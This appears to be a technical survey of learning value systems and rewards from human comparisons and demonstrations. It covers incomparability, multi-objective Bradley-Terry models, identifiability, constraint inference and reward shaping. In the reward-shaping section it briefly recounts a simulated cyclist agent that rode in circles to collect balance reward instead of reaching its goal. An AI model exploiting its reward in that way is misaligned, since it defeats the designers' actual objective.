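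Economists have found ways to distinguish indifference from incomparability by observing what people do. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose one or more items from menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose the whole menu might receive a random item from it, which is no loss to a person who finds them all equally good. Of the 100 participants whose choices were reasonably consistent, 83 per cent had at least one tie. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a sign of incomparability, which is that the person will pay a small price to postpone the decision, while someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay.

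### What discarding or forcing answers loses

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. They could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The program recorded "equally good" as a label of 0.5 and left the pairs that contractors couldn't compare out of its database.

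Leaving out the pairs a judge cannot rank removes the evidence of conflict between values. Suppose a judge ranks two routes only when one is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Every remaining answer fits any choice of positive weights, so the data contain no information about how the judge trades time against fuel. The program will still learn a single reward that ranks the highway against the city route, but that ranking will depend on details of the training rather than on the judge.

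Recording the pairs as ties causes a different problem. A tie between the city route and the highway implies that efficiency counts 2.7 times as much as sustainability. If the judge also can't rank a road that saves 0.4 in fuel and loses 0.3 in time, a second tie implies a ratio of 1.3. The program will compute some compromise between the two and report a precise ratio, even though the judge doesn't have one.

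If designers make judges state a preference, the answer depends on how the designers ask. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* cites a study of two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. When 104 people chose directly, 48 per cent took the first programme. In a matching task, where people supply a figure that would make the two programmes equally good, only 12 per cent of 170 people favoured it. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found that people who could defer a choice at a small cost were generally more consistent in the choices they made than people who had to choose. Presumably they deferred some of the choices on which they would have contradicted themselves.

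Inconsistent answers can also change what a whole group appears to want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied two data sets of human feedback for language models in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Conflicting values are only one possible cause of inconsistency, since people also answer questions on which they have no opinion.

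### Four answers and a hidden utility vector

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" as an informative answer. In its framework, comparison-based reinforcement learning, a judge sees two trajectories and gives one of four answers: the first is better ($\succ$), the second is better ($\prec$), they are equally good ($\approx$), or they are incomparable ($\parallel$). The environment is a Markov decision process in which the probabilities of these answers replace the reward function.

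Behind the answers is a hidden utility vector $\mathbf{u}(\tau)$, with one number per objective. The designers know how many objectives there are, but the judge never scores them separately. The answer depends on the difference $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{u}(\tau) - \mathbf{u}(\tau')$, and a model of the judge should meet four conditions:

- If the first trajectory is better on every objective by the same, ever larger amount, "first better" becomes the most likely answer.
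- If it is worse on every objective in the same way, "second better" does.
- As all the differences approach zero, "equally good" does.
- If the differences grow equally large but have mixed signs, "incomparable" does.

A judge's refusal to choose between two trajectories is an imperfect sign that objectives conflict, because a clip may have been unclear or the question ambiguous. Drago and colleagues set these cases aside and model only conflict between objectives. Some experiments they cite found that people put off decisions more often when options conflicted, but others found the same when options were similarly attractive.

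### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

The model that Drago and colleagues propose gives each answer a score $h$ and turns the scores into probabilities, as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model does for two answers:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) = \frac{\exp h_{\text{answer}}}{\exp h_{\succ} + \exp h_{\prec} + \exp h_{\approx} + \exp h_{\parallel}}.$$

With $d$ objectives and an average difference of $\bar{\delta}$, the scores are

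$$h_{\succ} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\prec} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\approx} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\parallel} = \gamma \sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2} + \beta.$$

The square root measures how unevenly the differences are spread over the objectives. The conflict sensitivity $\gamma$ sets how much this unevenness makes the judge more likely to answer "incomparable", while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the judge answers "equally good" and "incomparable" in general.

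For example, suppose we measure time and fuel in units a tenth as large as before, so that the highway is 3 worse than the city route on efficiency and 8 better on sustainability. Suppose also that a bypass beats the city route by 3 on efficiency and 8 on sustainability. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the settings Drago and colleagues use in their example, the probabilities are as follows.

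| Comparison with the city route | Difference | City is worse | City is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | (3, 8) | 96.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Highway | (−3, 8) | 19.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 76.5% |

For the highway, the scores are 2.5 for a preference, −2.5 for the opposite preference, 1 for "equally good" and $0.5 \times 11/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.9$ for "incomparable". If the utilities were ten times smaller, at −0.3 and 0.8, the most likely answer would be "equally good", at 43 per cent. In this model, "incomparable" is the most likely answer only when the conflict is large.

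The judge also accepts some trade-offs. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a preference is more likely than "incomparable" whenever the loss on one objective is less than about a sixth of the gain on the other. The first two scores sum all objectives with equal weight, so any value weights must already be included in the utilities.

$\gamma$ must be chosen carefully. At $\gamma = 1$, a route that is 8 better on one objective and equal on the other would most likely get the answer "incomparable", even though it is worse on neither, because the spread measures how much the differences vary in size, not whether any of them is negative. Drago and colleagues show that $\gamma$ must lie below 0.71 to prevent such answers with two objectives, and between 0.31 and 0.61 with three. With four, no value works, because $\gamma$ must be above 0.58 for a trajectory that is better on three objectives and worse by the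 same amount on the fourth to count as incomparable, but below 0.58 for one that is better on a single objective and equal on the rest to win.

### Why more answers may not be enough

A program learns the utilities by searching for those that make the recorded answers most probable. The search is easy when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), because once small steps no longer improve the fit, the program has found the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets the four conditions has a convex loss.

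The proof considers differences along a line such as $(x, -x)$, where the objectives pull in opposite directions. At both far ends, "incomparable" must be the likeliest of the four answers, so its probability stays above a quarter and its loss stays bounded. A convex loss that is bounded in both directions is constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability all along the line. "Equally good" must be likelier than that in the middle and less likely at the ends. Convexity allows such a peak only if the probability of "equally good" falls to zero at both ends, where the two preferences then share the remaining probability. If either preference had all of it, that preference would be likelier than "incomparable", so both stay above zero and, by the same argument, both are constant. The probability of "equally good" must then also be constant, at zero, which contradicts the requirement that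 it be the likeliest answer in the middle.

In the car-route example, an "incomparable" answer fits (−3, 8) and (8, −3) equally well, but it would have a probability of only 6 per cent under (2.5, 2.5), the point halfway between them. A program that starts on the wrong side for some pairs may therefore have to make its predictions worse before it can improve them.

The bounds on the learning error reflect this. They assume that the judge follows the formula exactly, that the comparisons are independent, and that each objective is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. For the best possible fit to $N$ comparisons, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the learned answer probabilities is, with high probability, at most of the order of

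$$R\,\Lambda\,d^{3/2}\,k \,/\, \sqrt{N},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the parameters and $\Lambda$ the feature differences between trajectories. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. If the program stops at a merely local optimum, the bound gains a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, which doesn't shrink however many comparisons there are. The answers that make this kind of feedback worth collecting are thus also the ones that make it hard to learn from.

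With two objectives, a program can avoid the extra term by trying every consistent choice of which objective favours which trajectory in the incomparable pairs, and solving a convex problem for each. The number of problems grows polynomially with the number of comparisons, but the exponent grows with the number of features, so the method is impractical for more than a few features. Drago and colleagues know of no efficient method for three or more objectives.

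### Reward vectors that give the same answers

Even perfect knowledge of the answer probabilities may not determine the utilities. Two ratios show what the probabilities contain:

$$\log\frac{P(\succ)}{P(\prec)} = \sum_i \delta_i, \qquad \log\frac{P(\parallel)}{P(\approx)} = \gamma \sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2} + \beta - \alpha.$$

The first gives the total difference and the second the spread. Anything that changes neither of them for any pair is undetectable.

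With one objective, the total is the utility itself. With two, if the total is 5 and the gap is 11, the utilities must be (−3, 8) or (8, −3). If the comparisons are varied enough, the only remaining ambiguity is whether the two objectives are swapped throughout. The program therefore learns two rewards but not which is efficiency and which is sustainability. A person can usually tell from the behaviour each one favours.

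With three objectives the ambiguity is far worse. The differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same total and the same spread, so the judge answers both in the same way, although the first trajectory dominates only in the first case. Subtracting each objective from two thirds of the total turns the first difference into the second, and doing this to every trajectory's utilities leaves all the judge's answers unchanged. If the objectives are speed, safety and comfort, a trajectory that is 3 better on safety alone becomes 2 better on speed, 1 worse on safety and 2 better on comfort. The program could therefore learn a "safety" reward that falls as safety rises and still match every answer. Infinitely many other rotations and reflections of the utilities also preserve the answers.

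The conflict sensitivity $\gamma$ adds another ambiguity. A large $\gamma$ with a small spread gives the same answers as a small $\gamma$ with a large spread, so the designer has to fix $\gamma$ in advance. If the judge's true $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the designer assumes 1.25, the program will shrink the spread to 40 per cent of its true size. The difference between the highway and the city route then changes from (−3, 8) to (0.3, 4.7), which makes the highway seem better on both values. Even with two objectives, the learned rewards are right for each value only if the designer knows $\gamma$.

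Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in a 5 × 5 grid world, with 5,000 comparisons per run from a simulated judge who follows their formula. They gave the program the judge's $\gamma$. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, it recovered both rewards well, apart from a constant. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the "top row" reward became positive at the target. These results agree with the theory, but Drago and colleagues leave tests with human judges, or with judges who depart from the formula, to future work.

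### What happens to the Pareto front

A designer may not need the exact rewards if the policies trained on them are good. Equal weights on the learned objectives always give the right policy, because the answers determine the total. Other weights $\mathbf{w}$ on the learned objectives act like the weights

$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\mathbf{1}}{d} + c\,U^{\top}\left(\mathbf{w} - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{d}\right)$$

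on the true ones. Here $\mathbf{1}/d$ stands for equal weights, $c$ is the true $\gamma$ divided by the assumed one, and $U$ is the undetectable rotation or reflection.

With two objectives, assuming too large a $\gamma$ only narrows the range of true weights the user can reach. At $c = 0.4$, moving the learned weight from 0 to 1 moves the true weight only from 0.3 to 0.7, though all the resulting policies are still optimal for some true weights. Assuming too small a $\gamma$ is more dangerous. At $c = 2$, a learned weight of 0.9 acts like true weights of 1.3 on one objective and −0.3 on the other, so the policy works against the second objective.

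With three objectives, the rotation can do this even when $\gamma$ is right. Under the two-thirds rule, putting all the weight on the first learned objective is the same as giving the true objectives weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Drago and colleagues show that the harm is limited, because no other policy can beat the resulting one on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

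The paper also proves that weights close enough to equal always lead to a policy on the true Pareto front. For three objectives, this safe region covers about 60 per cent of all possible weights, and it shrinks as the number of objectives grows. But a policy on the front can still be wrong for the user. Weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are inside the safe region, yet under the two-thirds rule they act like (0.07, 0.47, 0.47). Someone who asked mainly for the first objective would get a policy that nearly ignores it. Users would therefore have to choose a policy by watching how each one behaves, because the learned weights may not show which objectives it favours.

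### Judges who weigh the objectives first

A judge may instead weigh the objectives privately and always name a winner. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) assumes that the judge has hidden weights $\mathbf{w}$ and makes binary choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model on the weighted totals. It states that about $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to estimate the weights to within $\epsilon$ if the compared pairs differ in enough directions, and that no method can do fundamentally better. The printed proof of the first claim supports only $d/\epsilon^4$, though the faster rate is standard for logistic regression. The paper contains no experiments.

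Cherukuri and Lala say they aim to recover a hidden reward vector, but their algorithm takes each trajectory's vector return as input and fits only the weights. It therefore solves value system identification, using a grounding that someone else has supplied. Without a grounding, such a judge reveals one weighted total per trajectory, which many different combinations of reward vectors and weights can produce.

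The questions that the various methods ask therefore provide different information.

| Question | About the grounding | About the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better on this one value? | The order for that value, and the scale if the answers are graded or the noise is known | Nothing |
| Which is better under these stated weights? | All the values and their relative scale, if the weights vary enough | Nothing, as the question supplies them |
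| Which do you prefer overall? | Only the weighted total | The weights, if the grounding is known |
| Which do you prefer, or are they equal or incomparable? | Two unnamed objectives if $\gamma$ is known; with three or more, only the total and the spread | Nothing separate from the scale of each objective |

Adikari and colleagues vary the stated weights slightly around each teacher's own priorities. If every question used the same weights, the answers would determine only a single weighted total and leave all other combinations of the objectives undetermined. As with Pb-MORL, people would find questions with stated weights hard to answer, and Drago and colleagues make the same objection.

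Asking several judges for their overall preferences doesn't settle the grounding either. Suppose one driver gives efficiency 2/3 of the weight and sustainability 1/3, and another does the reverse. A program could define the first driver's weighted total as one "value" and the second driver's as another. Each driver would then seem to care about only one thing, and every prediction would stay the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that any invertible mixing of the shared rewards leaves the predictions unchanged if the program applies the inverse mixing to each person's weights. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts several directions of preference from ordinary comparisons. Principal component analysis selects one mixture by requiring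 these directions to be at right angles, but that is a convention, and people's values needn't follow it.

If the answers aren't labelled by person, the program may miss differences between people. A 50–50 split between two routes may come from two opposed camps or from drivers who are all undecided. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise answers from a mixed group can't identify its hidden types, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more options.

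Eldagla and colleagues tested how much individual variation a program can find when it does know who made each choice. They learned a shared reward for chatbot answers plus a personal correction for each user. In a simulated population with conflicting preferences, a user's own reward predicted unseen choices 40 percentage points better than another user's. In two large sets of real people's choices, the advantage was about zero, and in one of them, deleting all the personal corrections changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the other set, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so that set had enough data per person to detect a strong signal. The method could still have missed individual preferences that were weaker or took another form.

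## Prohibitions, context and other limits of a weighted sum

Even a person who can rank every option may have a ranking that no weighted sum reproduces. Given three policies with expected returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), an agent who wants balance picks the third, which is not the best under any choice of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner choosing among three sites. The first contains only one mineral, the second only another, and the third smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests.

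A program that assumes a weighted sum will misdescribe such an agent. Suppose the agent takes (4, 4) every time, and the program treats the three policies as single options and fits a maximum-entropy model with a noise level of 1. If the weights must sum to one, the best fit is (0.5, 0.5). The model then predicts (4, 4) only 15.5 per cent of the time, even though equal weights seem right for an agent that wants balance. If the weights can be any size but not negative, the best fit is zero for both values, as if the agent chose at random. If negative weights are also allowed, both weights will be negative, as if the agent wanted to harm both values, because (4, 4) has the smallest total.

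A different rule easily describes the agent. It scores each policy by the value on which the policy does worse, which gives 0, 0 and 4. The Tchebycheff function is a more general version of this rule. It selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10) and weights of 0.5 on both values, the largest weighted shortfalls are 5, 5 and 3, so the function selects (4, 4). Every policy on the Pareto front is optimal under this function for some weights.

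### Random policies and memory

Choosing between the first two policies by coin toss gives an average return of (5, 5), which is optimal for equal weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when policies can be random, the achievable expected returns form a convex shape with flat sides, and every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weighted sum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, an agent can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the front by randomising in at most one state.

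The weights still don't favor the coin toss over all the alternatives. With equal weights it scores 5, and so do (10, 0), (0, 10) and every other mixture of the two. A program could fit equal weights to an agent who insists on a fair coin, but it would then predict that the agent would be just as happy to get (10, 0) every time.

A coin toss also balances only the averages, since each toss yields either (10, 0) or (0, 10). An agent who applies the worse-value rule to the average outcome scores the coin 5, while one who applies it to each outcome separately scores the coin 0 and still prefers (4, 4). *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual Pareto front is based on expected returns, so random policies don't solve the problem for someone who wants balance every time.

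An agent can also alternate between actions instead of choosing at random. The 2014 survey gives an example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions beats always taking the third on both objectives. But the agent then has to remember its last action, whereas the IRL methods used for the firefighters and drivers assume that the choice of action depends only on the current state.

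Under the worse-value rule, even a single choice can depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent has to choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), because (7, 7) has a better minimum than (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), because (5, 5) has a better minimum than (9, 4). No reward that depends only on the current state and action can explain both choices, and a program that ignores the past would wrongly treat the difference as noise.

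### When a prohibition looks like a priority

Suppose a driver cares only about time, but a low-emission zone bans the driver's car from the city centre. So the driver always takes the highway, which is slower than the city route but uses less fuel. A program that doesn't know about the ban and assumes a fixed noise level will wrongly put all the weight on sustainability, because that weighting makes the highway most likely.

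Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result about this confusion. Suppose an agent maximises a reward $r$, plus a bonus for varied behaviour, while keeping its expected total of some cost $c$ below a limit. Under mild conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent without a limit whose reward is

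$$r(s,a) - \xi\,c(s,a)$$

for some penalty $\xi \geq 0$. Behaviour in one environment therefore can't show whether an agent is obeying a limit or weighing a cost. The two come apart when the price of compliance changes. If avoiding a street takes five extra minutes, a penalty worth ten minutes predicts the same route as a ban. If it takes an hour, the driver with the penalty uses the street and the driver with the ban doesn't.

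Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn bans and priorities together. They assume that several groups of agents weight the objectives differently but share the same forbidden states. A trajectory that enters a forbidden state has probability zero, and the others follow the maximum-entropy distribution for their group's weights. The trajectories are not labelled by group. The program starts with no bans and repeats three steps.

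1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each group.
2. Adjust each group's weights by maximum-entropy IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Among the states that no agent visited, find the one whose removal from the map makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Forbid it if the gain exceeds a threshold, and continue until no state qualifies.

Removing an unvisited state raises the probability of the recorded trajectories because the probability the model assigned to trajectories through that state is redistributed among the rest. With a single group, if the model assigns a total probability $p$ to trajectories through the state, removing it raises the log-probability of each recorded trajectory by $-\log(1-p)$. A threshold of 0.05 per trajectory therefore forbids an unvisited state if $p$ is more than about 5 per cent. At a threshold of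 0.5, $p$ must be more than about 39 per cent.

The method separates a ban from a dislike by checking whether the learned weights already explain what agents avoid. If an agent dislikes rocks, a low weight on rocks already predicts few visits, so a ban would add little. If the weights would send agents across a tile that they all avoid, a ban can explain why they avoid it. Differences between groups help, because a place that one group has no reason to visit may lie on another group's best route.

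### How well the bans were recovered

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with grass, rocks, plain ground and water, which was off limits. One simulated expert preferred to cross grass and the other rocks. Each supplied ten trajectories from the top left corner to the bottom right.

On a 5 × 5 grid, the inferred bans had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all agents have the same objectives. If each cell is scored as either right or wrong, that is an average of less than one wrong cell out of 25, compared with about six and nine.

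However, the separate weights can't explain this advantage. In 50 further runs, the error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two. The second group also made the 20 trajectories only about twice as probable, a very small improvement in fit for a model with an extra set of weights.

The experiment also doesn't clearly test whether the method can tell a ban from a dislike. Water had its own weight, which the method learned to be negative for both experts, so a strong enough dislike would have explained why they avoided it. A harder test would forbid only a few grass tiles, because no weight on grass could explain why an expert who likes grass avoids exactly those tiles. A road network with three value weights should allow a similar test, since those weights can't single out one street.

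With two groups, the program found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden states, but about 13 per cent of the states it declared forbidden were open. These errors are expected with so few trajectories. If 5 per cent of trajectories normally pass through an open state, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of 20 will. A higher threshold produced fewer false bans, but it can miss real ones.

The program considers only states that nobody visited, so it won't consider a rule that even one driver has broken once. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover softer limits, such as a speed limit that people occasionally exceed. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) does infer constraints of varying severity, but its method requires someone to rank groups of demonstrations.

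More varied demonstrations reduce the number of false bans. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that programs often forbid everything the expert didn't do. They use demonstrations of several tasks under the same constraint, since a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Even so, their condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to earn more by breaking the constraint. The firefighter simulation would need 2,000 such policies. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim for a policy that is as safe as the expert's and performs at least as well.

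### Values in order of priority

A ban is a special case of a lexicographic order, in which obeying the rule comes first and everything else second. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn such orders from comparisons. To stop tiny differences from deciding the matter, they add a threshold $\varepsilon_i$ below which a difference on reward $i$ doesn't count. The probability that $\tau$ is significantly better on reward $i$ is

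$$P_i(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_i\left(r_i(\tau)-r_i(\tau')-\varepsilon_i\right)\right)}.$$

The second reward matters only if neither trajectory is significantly better on the first. The program learns the rewards, their order and the thresholds together.

Thresholds can make preferences circular. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and errors are rare. Then (−0.6, 2) beats (0, 0), and (0, 0) beats (0.6, −2), both on the second reward. But (0.6, −2) beats (−0.6, 2), because their difference of 1.2 on the first reward exceeds the threshold. No single score can reproduce these preferences. They also don't fit the definition of a value system as a ranking, so adopting the model means changing what the program is supposed to learn.

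Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted an average white blood cell count of at least five, and only then a smaller tumour. From 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted new preferences with 92.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.1 per cent for a single reward. The gain is modest, given that the experts' answers came from the model the method assumes.

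They also studied 2.45 million preferences implied by liver transplant decisions in the United States. Need depends on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit is how many extra days a transplant would give. With a single reward, about 104 extra days of benefit make up for a 65-day difference in need, whereas in the lexicographic model, practically no benefit can make up for a larger difference in need.

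The second model matches how the system works. The system offers organs to the sickest patients first, and doctors then accept or refuse them, partly according to the expected benefit. Because the allocation rule and the doctors each make part of the decision, the learned order of priorities may come from the procedure rather than from any one person.

### Weights that depend on the situation

Someone may care mostly about time on a business trip and about scenery or fuel on holiday. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose to keep the weighted sum but let the weights vary with the context $c$:

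$$\mathcal{A}_j(c,\tau) = \sum_i w_i^j(c)\,\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(\tau).$$

All agents share one model of the grounding, which takes the features of a route as input. Each agent also has a model that turns features of the context, such as the purpose of the trip, into weights.

The proposed training has two levels. The grounding must fit experts' judgements about single values as well as possible, and the weights must then fit each agent's choices given that grounding. In practice, a penalty on grounding errors could enforce this, as in the train study.

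This priority matters because context can change what a value means as well as how important it is. A driver who avoids burning fuel in town may care more about sustainability there, or may think that a litre burned among many people does more harm. Doubling the weight on sustainability in town has the same effect on the total as doubling its reward there, so the driver's choices can't show which explanation is correct, but experts' judgements about sustainability could.

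The abstract reports no experiment. In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still listed context-dependent weights as future work, both in their paper on firefighters and drivers and in their paper on societies of agents. A test of such weights would need data on the same people in several contexts, which the Swiss train survey doesn't provide.

It would also need more data per person. With three values and four contexts, the program must learn eight independent weights for each agent instead of two. The 2025 abstract warns that a flexible model might even assign different weights at 9:00 and 9:01, and recommends limiting the number of contexts and, if possible, describing them by readable rules.

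### What a more flexible model costs

The weighted sum is attractive because its weights are readable and its scores add up over steps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider replacing the sum with a neural network, but say this would seriously harm interpretability. They see context-dependent weights as a possible way around the problem.

Context-dependent weights keep the score additive, as long as the current state includes the context. A driver might put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in densely populated areas, and each road segment would still have its own score. The route's score would depend on where the car burns fuel as well as how much it burns. The Tchebycheff function keeps one weight per value but isn't additive. If the ideal is (3, 3), two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0) reach it together, although each falls short on its own.

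More flexible models also allow more explanations for the same behaviour. If three drivers who choose without error all take the highway when it is 0.3 worse on time and 0.8 better on fuel, they may have quite different reasons. Observing more of their choices could reveal those reasons.

| Driver | Highway 1.0 worse on time, 0.8 better on fuel | Highway 1.0 worse on time, 5.0 better on fuel |
|---|---|---|
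| Weights (2, 1) on time and fuel | City | Highway |
| Time first, ignoring differences below 0.5 | City | City |
| Only time matters, but the city is off limits | Highway | Highway |

A program that fits only weighted sums would model the first driver correctly and the other two incorrectly. A program that allows all three models needs the additional choices to tell the models apart, and those choices may never occur in ordinary driving. If the weights can also depend on context, the program needs such choices in every context.

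A reasonable approach is to start with fixed weights and look at where the predictions fail. If everyone avoids a street that their weights favour, it is worth testing whether they treat it as prohibited. If the errors occur mostly on business trips, a second set of weights for those trips may help. A neural network could fit either pattern without anyone noticing which one it was.

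## What behaviour and comparisons leave undetermined

Given enough observed choices, a program can distinguish a driver who weighs time against fuel from one who obeys a ban. But some explanations predict exactly the same choices as each other, so more data can't separate them. A reward is partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

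Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see. If two rewards give the same output, an observer can't use that source to tell them apart. They also treat the intended use as a function, such as one that takes a reward and returns the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result.

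### Shaping, redistribution and rescaling

Potential shaping changes the reward of almost every step without changing which policy is best. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then add to each step the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

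Suppose a driver can reach the office by a bridge or a tunnel. There is no discounting, and the potentials are 1 at home, 3 at the bridge, −1 at the tunnel and 0 at the office.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | −2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Bridge to office | −3 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −6 |
| Home to tunnel | −4 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −6 |
| Tunnel to office | −2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |

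The total for the bridge route falls from −5 to −6 and the total for the tunnel route from −6 to −7, so the bridge is still better by 1. Both totals fall by the potential of the starting point, which is 1, because the driver gains the potential of each later state on entering that state and loses it again on leaving. But if the reward measures comfort, both halves of the bridge route are unpleasant in the original version, while the first half is perfectly comfortable in the new one.

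Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their converse, that no other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. For example, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) recall a simulated cyclist that received extra reward for staying balanced and learned to ride in circles instead of heading for its goal.

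When an action has several possible outcomes, redistribution changes their rewards but keeps the average the same. Suppose a mountain road is open half the time, which earns 0, and closed half the time, which earns −4. Changing these rewards to −1 and −3 keeps the average at −2, so a driver who has to choose before knowing whether the road is open makes the same choice. Redistribution doesn't apply to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' rewards, because they depend only on the state and the action, not on the outcome.

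Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other.

### What each kind of data can't detect

An error-free agent gives away only which actions are best. To build another reward that fits, choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for the future prospects of each state, and then any reward $R'$ for which

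$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \leq \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions only. The best actions must earn exactly enough to deliver the chosen prospects, and the other actions can earn anything less. A road that the driver rejects could therefore be slightly worse than the chosen road or a hundred times worse.

The behaviour of a noisily rational agent leaves much less of the reward undetermined. If the observer knows the noise level, shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that go undetected. This holds for both the causal-entropy model, in which the agent allows for its own future mistakes, and the Boltzmann-rational model, in which it makes mistakes but plans as if it will make none later.

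*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the rewards that fit a causal-entropy agent. Leaving out its time index, and with a noise level of 1, the formula is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s')\right].$$

Here $\nu(s)$ can be any number, and each choice of $\nu$ gives exactly one reward. If the simulated firefighter's task had discounting and no time limit, the firefighter's behaviour would therefore leave 400 numbers undetermined, one per state, in the 2,000 rewards for state-action pairs.

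Even so, the program could recover the firefighters' weights. With the grounding fixed, it has to choose among weighted sums of two known rewards. Two sets of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ produce the same noisy behaviour only if the difference between the sums, $\sum_i (w_i - w'_i) R_{v_i}$, is a shaping term. This is unlikely, but it would happen if a designer added a value called "progress", measured by how many kilometres each step brings the driver closer to the destination. Every completed trip from the same starting point would then earn the same total, so nobody could learn from a driver's routes how much the driver cares about progress.

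Skalse and colleagues work out the corresponding results for comparisons. The table assumes unlimited data and a known noise level wherever there is noise.

| Data | Changes that go undetected |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions best |
| A noisily rational policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories and parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |
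| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, plus positive rescaling and possibly more |
| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, plus positive rescaling but nothing more |

A person comparing lotteries might choose between a guaranteed trip by the bridge and a coin toss between two other routes. If the person cares only about average value, such choices determine how large one difference in value between routes is relative to another, without relying on the person's mistakes.

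Expert judgements about parts of trajectories are useful because shaping changes the parts' totals by different amounts. If an expert rates the discomfort of the road to the bridge separately, the program can no longer assign that discomfort to the next road.

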